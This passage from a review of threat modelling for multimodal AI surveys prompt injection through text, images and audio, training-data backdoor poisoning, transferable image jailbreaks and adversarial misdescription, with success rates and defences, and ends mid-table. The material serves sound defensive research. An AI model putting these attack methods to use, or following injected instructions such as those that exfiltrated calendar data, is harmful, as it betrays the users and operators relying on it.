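The 2024 analysis also covers leaks between modalities. OpenAI appeared to be adding words about ethnicity to users' image requests to counter bias in its image generator. One picture generated from a request for Homer Simpson included a name tag with a misspelt version of the added words. A text filter on the reply would have missed them because they were part of the image.

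### Component or actor

OWASP (2025), a community that publishes free security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, adding to its existing Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. The new list took more than a year and involved over 100 contributors. According to Cyber Security News, the 2026 edition of the LLM list distinguishes between a model used as a component and a model used as an actor. Once a model has tools, persistent memory and the right to execute actions, teams should use both lists.

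A support chatbot that answers from a shop's manuals is a component, and the LLM list covers threats such as prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information. If the chatbot can also look up accounts, remember customers and issue refunds, it becomes an actor, and the team has to ask whose authority it uses for a refund and what happens if someone changes its goal. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* names tool misuse and identity and privilege abuse among the agentic categories. The two lists overlap on excessive agency, where a model has more power than its task requires, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that the LLM list's entry on it refers readers to the agentic list.

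A system may meet only some of the conditions for being an actor. For example, a voice assistant may remember earlier conversations but have no tools, and an office program may draft an e-mail that only a person can send. AWS's four levels of agency describe these intermediate cases in more detail.

### Threats to the people in the data

LINDDUN is a privacy counterpart to STRIDE. Its seven threat types are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. Non-repudiation is a security property in STRIDE but a threat in LINDDUN. For example, a log that proves who placed an order protects a shop, but a stored voice recording could stop an employee from plausibly denying that they asked an HR chatbot a sensitive question.

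Liao and colleagues adapted LINDDUN, a privacy threat-modelling method, to generative AI in March 2026. They reviewed around 60 papers, then used the existing method to analyse a personnel chatbot with text and voice input and found 127 privacy threats. They then added 100 examples and nine threat characteristics, which are the more specific conditions under each threat type. One new characteristic covers invented personal data that someone may treat as accurate. Another covers interference with personal decisions, such as when a chatbot echoes a user's views and pushes the user towards a drastic choice.

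To test the extension, three researchers analysed a multi-agent assistant that could book travel, write messages and store memories. They listed 98 threats, of which only nine depended on a new characteristic, and they found no need for further characteristics. This suggests that the existing structure can describe most privacy threats from agents. But the researchers left out interactions that didn't involve generative AI or that they had already covered with the chatbot. The team that built the extension ran the test itself, and two industry practitioners reviewed the results. The test also doesn't show how many of the other 89 threats an analyst would have found without the new examples.

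Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PriMod4AI*, argue that LINDDUN doesn't cover attacks on the model itself, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether someone's record was in the training data. Liao and colleagues place this attack under LINDDUN's "detecting" type. The two groups partly agree, because Savaliya and colleagues also assign each attack to its closest LINDDUN type. Even when an existing type fits an attack, an analyst who has never heard of the attack is unlikely to write it down. Savaliya and colleagues address this by having a language model draft threats for each data flow, using the seven most relevant entries from their collection of privacy threats.

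### How the methods treat connections and modalities

| Method | Integration pattern | Modality |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI | Organised by stage of the model's life | Not an organising category |
| ThreatFinderAI | Depends on the assets the analyst draws | Not an organising category |
| MITRE ATLAS | Some techniques need a connection, such as a plugin | Not an organising category |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Separates direct from indirect prompt attacks | Not an organising category |
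| MAESTRO | Designed for agents | Not an organising category |
| MATA | Organised by what the model can reach | An entry on leaks between modalities |
| Microsoft's guidance | Considers tools, memory and autonomy | A warning that images and audio can influence behaviour |
| OWASP's two lists | Component or actor | Images and audio as routes for prompt injection |
| LINDDUN extension | Labels for chatbot and agent examples | Voice and images mentioned, but no label for them |

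Most of these methods give more attention to how a model is connected than to what kind of data it receives. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 entry on prompt injection covers instructions in images, audio tracks, retrieved content and stored memory. An analyst using this entry will remember that a photo can carry instructions. But the same entry covers both photos and voice messages, so the analyst has to work out separately where the system resizes the photo or transcribes the message.

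Generated speech and pictures fit the ten LLM categories even less well. Fraud committed with a cloned voice, for example, doesn't clearly belong in any of them, because the user is the attacker and the product may be working as designed.

### Three methods on one system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods on a real system in July 2026. Their literature search a year earlier had produced 337 candidate papers, of which they kept eight. Only one of the eight included a usability study, and it concerned traditional machine learning. They selected ThreatFinderAI and two methods without a software tool:

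- The *AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) Framework* sorts assets into groups such as data, model, environment and process, with STRIDE threats and possible responses for each group.
- *ADMIn* starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs, and gives advice on which threats to address first.

The small firm's system reads e-mails and PDF attachments and writes reports, using language models from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The researchers analysed only the processes that use a language model and the flows into and out of them. They count three such processes when describing the system but analyse four: PDF processing, e-mail processing, preparation of customer records and report generation.

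The researchers applied each method and matched the threats it produced to the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list. The table shows where they found a threat in each category.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
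| Supply chain | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
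| Unbounded consumption (exhausting computing resources) | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

AIaaS covered three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods covered four each. None of the methods identified excessive agency or a supply-chain threat, although the firm depends on an outside company for its models. In source-sink terms, the methods worked well for data entering the model but poorly for what happens to its output, which the output handling, excessive agency and misinformation categories concern.

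The researchers credit ThreatFinderAI with the broadest support, but it covered the same four categories as ADMIn. It marked 21 processes and flows across those categories, compared with 18 for ADMIn. ThreatFinderAI also draws on OWASP material, which may help when it is assessed against an OWASP list.

"None" in the table doesn't prove that a method overlooked a real flaw, because nobody had independently established which flaws the system contained. The researchers also left a category empty whenever a match was unclear, which may have lowered the scores. They set aside the other processes in the diagram, which may have excluded some of the places where the model's output takes effect.

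The trial covers one system that receives e-mails and PDF files, so it provides no evidence about speech or video, and little about agents with wide permissions. It can show which categories the three methods reached, but not how much they improved on ordinary STRIDE, which many teams already use, because it did not compare them with it.

### What practitioners think

Seven of the firm's developers then read a report on the three methods and rated each on seven points, using a six-step scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on every point, including the effort that regular use would require. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve human behaviour as well as technology.

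AIaaS scored above ADMIn for identifying important threats and for revealing ones the team would have overlooked. Yet AIaaS missed prompt injection, which the developers named among the most valuable findings and one called "a real eye-opener". The researchers suggest that AIaaS benefited from its more detailed descriptions, and that ADMIn's section on attacking models mattered less to a firm that doesn't build its own.

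The developers hadn't applied any of the methods, so these ratings are first impressions and the effort scores are predictions. The report they read included the researchers' coverage results, which may have influenced their ratings, and with only seven people, one or two unusual answers can shift an average noticeably. Their comments on adoption may be more useful. They wanted templates, a short training session, clear responsibility for each finding and a link to the ticketing system they already use.

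An earlier paper, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024), compared the attackers that researchers assume with the conditions reported in a survey of people who use AI in industry. It found that the attacks researchers study were relevant in practice, but that researchers often gave the attacker information that real attackers would seldom have. NVIDIA's traffic-light demonstration is open to this objection.

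Jedrzejewski and colleagues, who work with an industrial partner, consider existing tools immature and academic threat models unsuitable for industry. They propose using a language model to draft threat models and keep them up to date. In an early trial, they gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo a description of a simple application. The chatbot offered to analyse the whole system or a single component, using either OWASP's list or ATLAS. The researchers hadn't yet measured the quality of the resulting threat models, and they note that no agreed benchmark exists for doing so.

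### One common method or several

The strongest argument for a common method is that threat modelling takes time and usually requires a security specialist. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study by Scandariato and colleagues, who found that even STRIDE was relatively time-consuming and that analysts using it missed threats. A firm that used a different method for each product would have to train its staff several times, and would find the results hard to compare because differences between threat models might come from the methods rather than the products. The catalogues, at least, are becoming easier to combine, because OWASP (2026) links its latest LLM list to ATLAS, NIST's guidance and its own agentic list.

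Practitioners disagree about how much is new. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) quotes John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, as writing that "Once AI began taking actions, the nature of security changed forever". Brauchler holds that these systems don't necessarily need novel security practices, because familiar measures such as access controls and output checks still apply. Both can be right about an agent that issues refunds. A spending limit is an old control, but a team may not realise it needs one until someone points out that a customer's photo can trigger a refund.

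The evidence supports tailoring the catalogue of threats more strongly than tailoring the procedure. AIaaS uses the familiar STRIDE categories but missed prompt injection in all four processes because its catalogue didn't include that threat. Liao and colleagues kept LINDDUN's procedure and seven threat types, and needed new characteristics for only nine of the 98 threats in their agent. A team could therefore use one diagram and one procedure for all its products, and change the examples to suit each product's connections and modalities.

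Liao and colleagues label each example in their collection by domain, so an analyst can filter for chatbots or agents, and they designed the labels so that others can add new domains. Someone could add an audio domain, with examples such as a safety check that works from a faulty transcript. A trial could then give two similar teams the same voice product, give only one team the audio examples, and measure how many confirmed flaws each team finds and how long each team takes.

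## Experiments with text and image inputs

A threat model should list instructions in images separately if they work where plain-text instructions would fail, or if they get past a check that would have caught the plain text. Experiments with images therefore need a comparison with plain text, which an attacker can use against nearly every system.

### Written instructions, visible and invisible

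In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe medical images that each showed a confirmed cancer, and added a typed instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. Typed instructions and instructions written in the image were both harmful in almost all the comparisons, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted them better than the other models.

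A later study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), compared typed instructions with writing in surgical video on the same tasks. A typed instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 45%, and writing across the whole clip cut it to 50%. The writing in the video was no more effective than the typed instruction, but a filter for typed text does not receive it.

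To use the written version, an attacker needs control of some text that the system will process, such as an e-mail or a product review. A filter can catch familiar wordings, but the attacker can rephrase them. Human competitors got past all 12 published defences that Willison discussed.

Text can also contain invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes zero-width characters, which join or separate letters without taking up space. A paragraph containing them can look ordinary to a person while giving the model extra tokens. Clusmann and colleagues list these characters as a possible way to carry an injection, but their own typed attack used visible text, so their results don't show how often models follow instructions in hidden text.

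Ordinary software can delete invisible Unicode characters before the prompt is assembled, without relying on a model's judgement. Deleting all of them would corrupt some Persian text and emoji, however, and wouldn't remove white text on a white page. A stricter design renders the document as an image and runs optical character recognition on it. This usually leaves out both kinds of hidden text but introduces recognition errors.

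### Poisoned training text

An attacker can also plant text before a model is trained. Large models learn from public web pages, and some of those pages may create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

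Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

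The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as a noticeable breakdown. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't produce a working backdoor. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. A shop that fine-tunes a model on thousands of legitimate customer messages therefore can't assume that they will prevent a few hundred malicious ones from planting a backdoor.

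The experiments don't show that an attacker could get a backdoor into a finished commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. A backdoor that misuses an agent's tools might also need more examples than one that produces gibberish, which is a simpler behaviour.

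Filtering the data before training is the obvious defence, but the percentage of poisoned documents a filter removes is a misleading measure of protection, because an attack needs a constant number of them to succeed. If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who plants 2,500 still has 250 left.

On the system diagram, poisoning enters at the training data store, so an organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model (AWS's scopes 4 and 5) should include it in its own threat model, while a customer who buys a finished model can only assess the supplier. In both cases the trigger must later reach the prompt, and a retrieved document could deliver it as easily as a user could.

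### Readable words in a picture

Clusmann and colleagues tested the image version of their attack with images from 18 patients, including liver scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They wrote the false instruction in large, faint or tiny letters beside the medical image, or in a separate picture sent just before it. Each model received 216 queries, including the typed version of the attack and the unaltered controls. A physician judged whether each answer missed the cancer.

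| Model | Missed the cancer, no attack | Missed the cancer, with injection | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The success rate here is the increase in missed cancers, not the share of attempts that ended in a wrong answer, because the models missed many cancers even when not attacked. The injection figures combine the text and image versions.

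Faint writing worked about as well as bold writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of cancers with bold writing but only 14% with faint writing. The second figure is lower than its rate with no attack, so chance clearly had a large effect in these small groups. Words hidden from people may also go undetected by some models, but defenders can't rely on that.

Clusmann and colleagues tried two defences. One added a sentence reminding the model of its ethical duties. The other gave a second copy of the model the first copy's answer and told it to search the image for malicious content. Neither helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical reminder reduced successful injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 35 to 15 of 54 scenarios (64.8% to 27.8%). The second defence may have achieved so little because the second copy processes the same image and so receives the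 same hostile instruction.

The attacker in these tests needed only an opportunity to alter an image on its way to the hospital's system, without access to the model's parameters. An outside radiology practice or a malicious browser extension could provide that opportunity.

These models date from 2024. In a press release, DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, claims that the newer models GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 are susceptible to an attack it calls InkJect. DeepKeep hid instructions in an image in a public code repository and had a developer ask a model to build a feature using that repository. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use.

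The release notes that success rates varied between models but doesn't give them, so it can't show whether the attack works usually or rarely. DeepKeep also asserts that little more than one academic paper deals with this route, which is hard to reconcile with the two medical studies above. More usefully, it reports that skewed lettering got past scanners based on character recognition, while the model could still read it.

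Lettering that the scanner can't recognise matters on the native path, because the model may still follow it. On the conversion path, lettering that the recogniser can't read never reaches the model.

### Words that appear only after resizing

The security firm Trail of Bits built images that look harmless at full size but show a written instruction once the system has shrunk them (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025). The attack worked on Google Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and API, as well as on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the agent product Genspark.

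In the main demonstration, a user uploaded such a picture to the command-line tool. The hidden instruction appeared only after resizing, and the tool offered no preview, so the user did not see it. The tool was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, and the default configuration approved every tool call automatically. The model followed the instruction and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's e-mail address without the user's approval.

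Even a resizing method that combines many pixels can be open to attack. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some of them more weight. An attacker who changes the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of a picture can alter the small copy far more than the full-size one.

The attacker doesn't need access to the model but does need to know how the product resizes images. Software libraries implement the same resizing method differently, so Trail of Bits first sent test patterns through each product and identified the method from the distortions. Anyone with an account could probably do the same. The firm showed that the attack is possible on several products but gave no success rates. A Black Hat Europe talk on the same research extended the idea to other preprocessing steps, including audio transformations.

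Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, and advises against searching for a safer resizing method. Where resizing is unavoidable, the user should see the copy that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size original, which would falsely reassure a careful user. A preview doesn't help when a system processes supplier photos overnight with nobody watching. In that case, a scan for text could catch the instruction if it runs on the shrunken copy. The firm considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call.

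### Computed changes and the problem of transfer

In an NVIDIA demonstration, altering a picture of a traffic light changed an open model's answer from "stop" to "go". "Go" had overtaken "stop" by the eighth of 20 rounds of adjustment, which shows how quickly a computed attack can work when the attacker has the model. However, the demonstration used only one picture, one question and one model.

Most attackers don't have the model behind a commercial product, so they depend on transfer, in which an image prepared on an open model also works on the closed one. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 Zou and colleagues computed text strings on open models that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Early results for images were weaker. Images computed by Qi and colleagues made other models'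 answers more toxic but didn't fully jailbreak them.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer systematically on more than 40 open models. They optimized images to make a model answer harmful requests, which always worked on the model used for the optimization. The same images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimized on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but not a ninth.

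The picture transferred only between very similar models. When two models had identical starting parameters and overlapping training data, it raised the second model's score for answers that were both harmful and helpful from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. It also worked on later versions of the same model, but less well as training continued. The researchers came near the maximum score when they worked from eight models closely related to the target. They report that serious efforts to produce wider transfer failed, but they don't claim it is impossible.

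Later work has found more transfer between models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, computed a single image on one open model while randomly moving, rotating and resizing it. On five other open models, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 6% to 52% on one set of questions and from 41% to 71% on another. On three small commercial models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), the average rose from 20% to 32%. Two older methods did worse on these commercial models than asking the question with no attack.

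The 12-point rise probably overstates the picture's effect, because Cui and colleagues also reworded the request to encourage a compliant answer, while the 20% comes from the plain request. In their tests on the open model LLaVA, the rewording alone raised success on one set of questions from 21% to 91%, and the picture added less than two points. On Qwen2.5-VL, the rewording had almost no effect and the picture raised success to 36%. They give no such breakdown for the commercial models.

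FigStep, an older jailbreak that writes part of the forbidden request as readable text in an image, succeeded nearly as often as the computed picture on the same five open models (67% compared with 71%). An attacker using FigStep has to make a new image for every request, but needs no model or computation to do so.

*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reported somewhat similar average success rates for older and larger commercial models: 17% on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These attacks also used pictures computed on an open model. None of these jailbreak tests covers the leading commercial models of 2026.

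### When the model describes the wrong thing

The evidence is very different when the attacker only wants the model to describe a picture wrongly. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of attack on 1,000 ordinary photos, each paired with a photo of something else. The researchers used five open models to alter each original until its encoded form resembled its partner's. They then asked commercial models to describe the altered photo, and counted a success when another model judged that the description matched the partner's subject.

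In August 2026, the attack succeeded in 56% to 61% of attempts on three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Accidental matches can't explain these rates, because one older method succeeded in only about 0.1% of attempts on a slightly earlier group of models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from ordinary browser interfaces in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered image of a panda as a dog. Newer models aren't necessarily more vulnerable. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found GPT-5 models more robust than GPT-4.1 in tests that altered both a picture and its caption.

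A plausible reason for the difference is that image encoders train on similar pictures and so learn similar features for dogs and pandas. A change that shifts several encoders' outputs toward "dog" will therefore probably do the same to another encoder. A jailbreak also has to overcome the language model's training to refuse, which differs between developers.

Jia and colleagues also processed the altered photos in six ways before sending them to six commercial models. The table gives the average success rate after this processing.

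| Processing step | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels | 77.8% |
| Smoothing (total-variation minimisation) | 73.7% |
| ComDefend, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds the picture | 61.8% |
| Median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a neural network that tries to restore the original | 58.7% |

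Even the best step left more than half of the attacks working. These figures come from 100 pairs of photos. On the full 1,000 pairs, attacks on the same six models without defences succeeded 75.0% of the time on average, so the smaller set seems to have been easier for the attacker. The comparison between steps is therefore more informative than the exact rates. An attacker who knew which step a product used could also prepare pictures to survive it.

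The attacks succeeded 67% of the time on average, but they are a practical danger in a narrower range of situations than that rate implies. A customer who wants a refund for an undamaged kettle can send a photo of a scorched one instead of computing alterations to an image. An altered photo is useful when the attacker wants a person and a model to interpret the same image differently. For example, a seller might list a banned product with a photo that buyers recognise but the marketplace's automatic check identifies as a lamp.

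### Pictures that stand for words

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes an attack that uses a sequence of images containing no text or computed noise. When the researchers showed models pictures of a printer, a person waving and a globe, the models interpreted the sequence as a puzzle meaning "print hello world" and wrote the program. Other sequences stood for commands to read or delete a file.

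This attack works on the native path, where the model can combine the meanings of pictures and words. A character recogniser finds no letters in the picture, so a filter behind it has nothing to check. The conversion path stops the attack because no text from the picture reaches the model. If a design uses another model to describe the picture, the description may spell out the command, but a text filter can then inspect it.

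NVIDIA recommends checks on what the model is about to do, including explicit confirmation before sensitive actions. NVIDIA reports demonstrations but no success rates. Developers train these models to solve picture puzzles, so the demonstrations don't show whether a puzzle in the corner of a web page would divert a model from another task. Readable words seem easier for an attacker to use, unless a scanner blocks them.

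### Which image threats to include

| Image threat | What the attacker needs | Where to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable words | Control of a picture or part of one | Every system that accepts images |
| Words revealed by resizing | The same, and knowledge of the resizing step | Every system that shrinks images for the model |
| Picture puzzles | Control of a picture | Native-path systems whose output can trigger actions |
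| Computed misdescription | Control of a picture, and open models with similar encoders | Systems that act on the model's description of a picture |
| Computed jailbreak or exact chosen output | The model or a close copy | Systems built on open models, including fine-tuned ones |

Readable words in an image rank first because they need the least skill and have worked on models from several developers. The ranking is the same for a chat page and an agent that operates a screen, although the consequences differ. Resizing and picture puzzles also deliver instructions, so the same limits on tools and data cover all three attacks. The analyst needs separate entries mainly to put the scans in the right place.

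Some computed attacks don't require a copy of the model. A team that uses a closed commercial model can give computed jailbreaks a low priority, since the evidence that they transfer is modest and readable text is an easier method. It can't dismiss misdescription for the same reasons. User confirmation may not help against misdescription either, because the user sees a normal photo. The marketplace would need evidence from outside the picture, such as the seller's history or the product's barcode.

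A company that fine-tunes an open model should assume attackers can obtain a close copy, even if it keeps its version private. This is a reasonable precaution because attacks transferred partially between related models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, though some changes in training removed the effect entirely. The company can measure its exposure by computing attack images on the public version and testing them on the fine-tuned one.

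## Experiments with audio inputs

A microphone picks up anyone within earshot, as well as a television or a video playing on the user's phone. Speech carries tone and clues to the speaker's identity along with the words. A listener can't skim a recording, because ten minutes of sound take about ten minutes to play.

### Instructions hidden in a recording

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026) tested an attacker who can alter a recording but neither knows nor controls the user's request. For example, the recording might be of a meeting that a user asks an assistant to summarise.

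The AudioHijack method uses an adversarial perturbation to carry out an indirect prompt injection. The attacker chooses a sentence for the model to produce, such as one agreeing to search the web, and computes changes to an audio recording that make the model likely to produce it. Nobody speaks the sentence in the recording. Once the model has written the sentence, it tends to continue as if the user had made the request, and may call a tool to carry it out.

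Because the attacker doesn't know the request, Chen and colleagues optimised each recording against 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others. They also favoured changes that increased the model's attention to the recording, which is the weight the recording's tokens have when the model computes the next token. On one model, recordings optimised against a single request worked on 18% to 65% of new requests, compared with more than 77% for recordings optimised against many.

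Some audio models convert sound into tokens from a fixed list, which blocks gradients much as a text vocabulary does. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a weighted mixture of tokens, instead of a single token, when they calculated the gradient. They disguised their changes to the audio as room echo.

They tested 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, giving false information, delivering a phishing link, adopting another persona and misusing tools. Average success rates on new requests ranged from 79% to 96%. Both the highest and lowest averages were for tool misuse, which they tested on three models. The highest was for a single web search, and the lowest was for listing the user's calendar and then e-mailing it to the attacker. Voxtral-Mini completed the calendar task only 59% of the time, largely because it often asked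 the user to confirm before sending the e-mail.

The evidence that users wouldn't notice the alterations is weaker. Chen and colleagues used computed measures of sound quality rather than listeners' judgments. They also compared each altered recording with a copy of the original that already had echo added, so the scores don't account for the echo, which a user might notice in a familiar song.

### Commercial agents and defences

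Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The table gives the share of recordings that produced the intended misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
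| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Delivers a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are probably higher than a new attack would achieve, because the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on an open model. Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini have open versions that an attacker can download. Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different language model, and the attack still transferred to some extent. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks between models that shared an encoder. The two results aren't directly comparable, because making a model claim to hear nothing doesn't require overcoming its safety training.

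The attacker needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one, but little equipment. The released code, *Artifact of AudioHijack (IEEE S&P 2026)*, requires a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory and takes 3 to 10 hours per model to prepare and test all 15 target responses.

Most of the defences had little effect. A warning in the prompt, with examples of attacks, lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours. When the researchers asked the model to check its own response, it caught 28% of attacks. Two other detectors checked whether the output changed sharply after software masked or distorted the sound. Masking gave too many errors for practical use, and distortion was little better than guessing.

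The best detector measured how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's request to the recording. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attacker prepared recordings that shifted attention less, the detector caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Customers who use a model through an API usually can't run this detector, because it needs the model's attention weights.

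Controlling tool calls at the sink may be more practical. AudioHijack makes the model write out the unwanted call, so ordinary software can block a download from an unapproved site or an e-mail to an unknown address. Chen and colleagues didn't test such blocking, but Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation had a similar effect.

### Instructions spoken aloud

An attacker without the model's parameters can simply speak. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, added audible sounds or speech to recordings and tested five models in four scenarios:

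- *Interference:* the sound of a flushing toilet leads the model to place an office conversation in a bathroom.
- *Instruction following:* the model answers a question spoken in the recording instead of the one the user typed.
- *Context injection:* a spoken stereotype about women or men biases the model's judgement of the speaker's abilities.
- *Judgement hijacking:* a voice tells a model that is rating emotion or sound quality to treat the recording as an example of the top score.

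The instruction-following scenario is the closest to AudioHijack. The table shows how often the model answered the spoken question instead of the typed one, with and without a system prompt telling it to ignore competing instructions.

| Model | No defensive prompt | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 90% | 68% |
| SALMONN | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 8% | 2% |
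| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6% | 4% |

A team can't infer from one model's result how another model will behave, or even how the same model will behave in another scenario. GPT-4o-audio-preview almost always answered the spoken question, but the spoken stereotypes hardly affected it. Resistance to audible instructions also doesn't protect a model against hidden ones. Phi-4-Multimodal ignored 94% of the spoken questions, but AudioHijack made it misuse tools in 78% to 92% of attempts.

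Hou and colleagues found that models better at following instructions tended to be less robust, though five models are too few to establish a general rule. Chen and colleagues list SALMONN as unable to follow spoken instructions, which may partly explain its middling result. The spoken questions were also harmless and close to the topic of the recording, so a model had little reason to treat them as an attack. A spoken demand to forward the user's mail might succeed less often.

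### From a file to a room

Chen and colleagues supplied every recording as a file or through an API. They didn't play any through a loudspeaker or test a physical device. If x is the original sound, d the attacker's change, h the echo of the room and n the background noise, a microphone in the room receives

h ∗ (x + d) + n,

where ∗ stands for the operation that applies the echo to the sound. The attacker has to find a change that survives many unknown rooms and noises, much like someone designing an adversarial sticker for unknown lighting.

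The evidence is mixed on whether computed noise works when played in a room. In a study by Peri and colleagues, cited by Hou and colleagues, computed attacks on speech models succeeded 90% of the time with access to the model but only 10% without it, and neither rate accounts for how a room distorts sound. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* that such attacks do work outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues also cite Devil's Whisper, a 2020 method for physical attacks on commercial speech-recognition devices. A threat model for a smart speaker shouldn't rule out computed noise, but ordinary speech is the more likely attack because it requires no access to the model's parameters and carries well across a room.

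Hidden changes are a greater concern for uploaded files, especially long ones. A 15-second altered passage caused the smallest model that Chen and colleagues tested to output that it heard nothing in 97% of attempts with one-minute clips and 58% with ten-minute clips. A 30-second passage raised the rate for ten-minute clips to 89%. A person who checked only a few excerpts could easily miss the altered passage. Online meetings fall between uploaded files and sound picked up in a room, because participants' audio arrives digitally but the calling software usually compresses it and suppresses noise first.

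Sampling can also turn a sound people can't hear into one that is audible in the model's input. A recording with 16,000 samples a second can represent frequencies only up to 8 kHz. If a device samples an inaudible 21 kHz tone at that rate without filtering it first, the tone appears in the recording at 5 kHz, which people can hear. This resembles the image-resizing attack, and the remedy is to filter out frequencies above 8 kHz before sampling.

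### Jailbreaks and tone of voice

In a spoken jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the audio doesn't have to be disguised from people nearby. Song, Jiang and colleagues (*Audio Jailbreak*, 2025) turned 1,495 written jailbreaks into speech, using synthetic voices in four English accents, and tried them on seven models. Success rates ranged from 14% on SALMONN to 95% on SpeechGPT. They also tested the written versions on four of the models.

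| Model | Typed jailbreaks | Spoken jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 19.0% |
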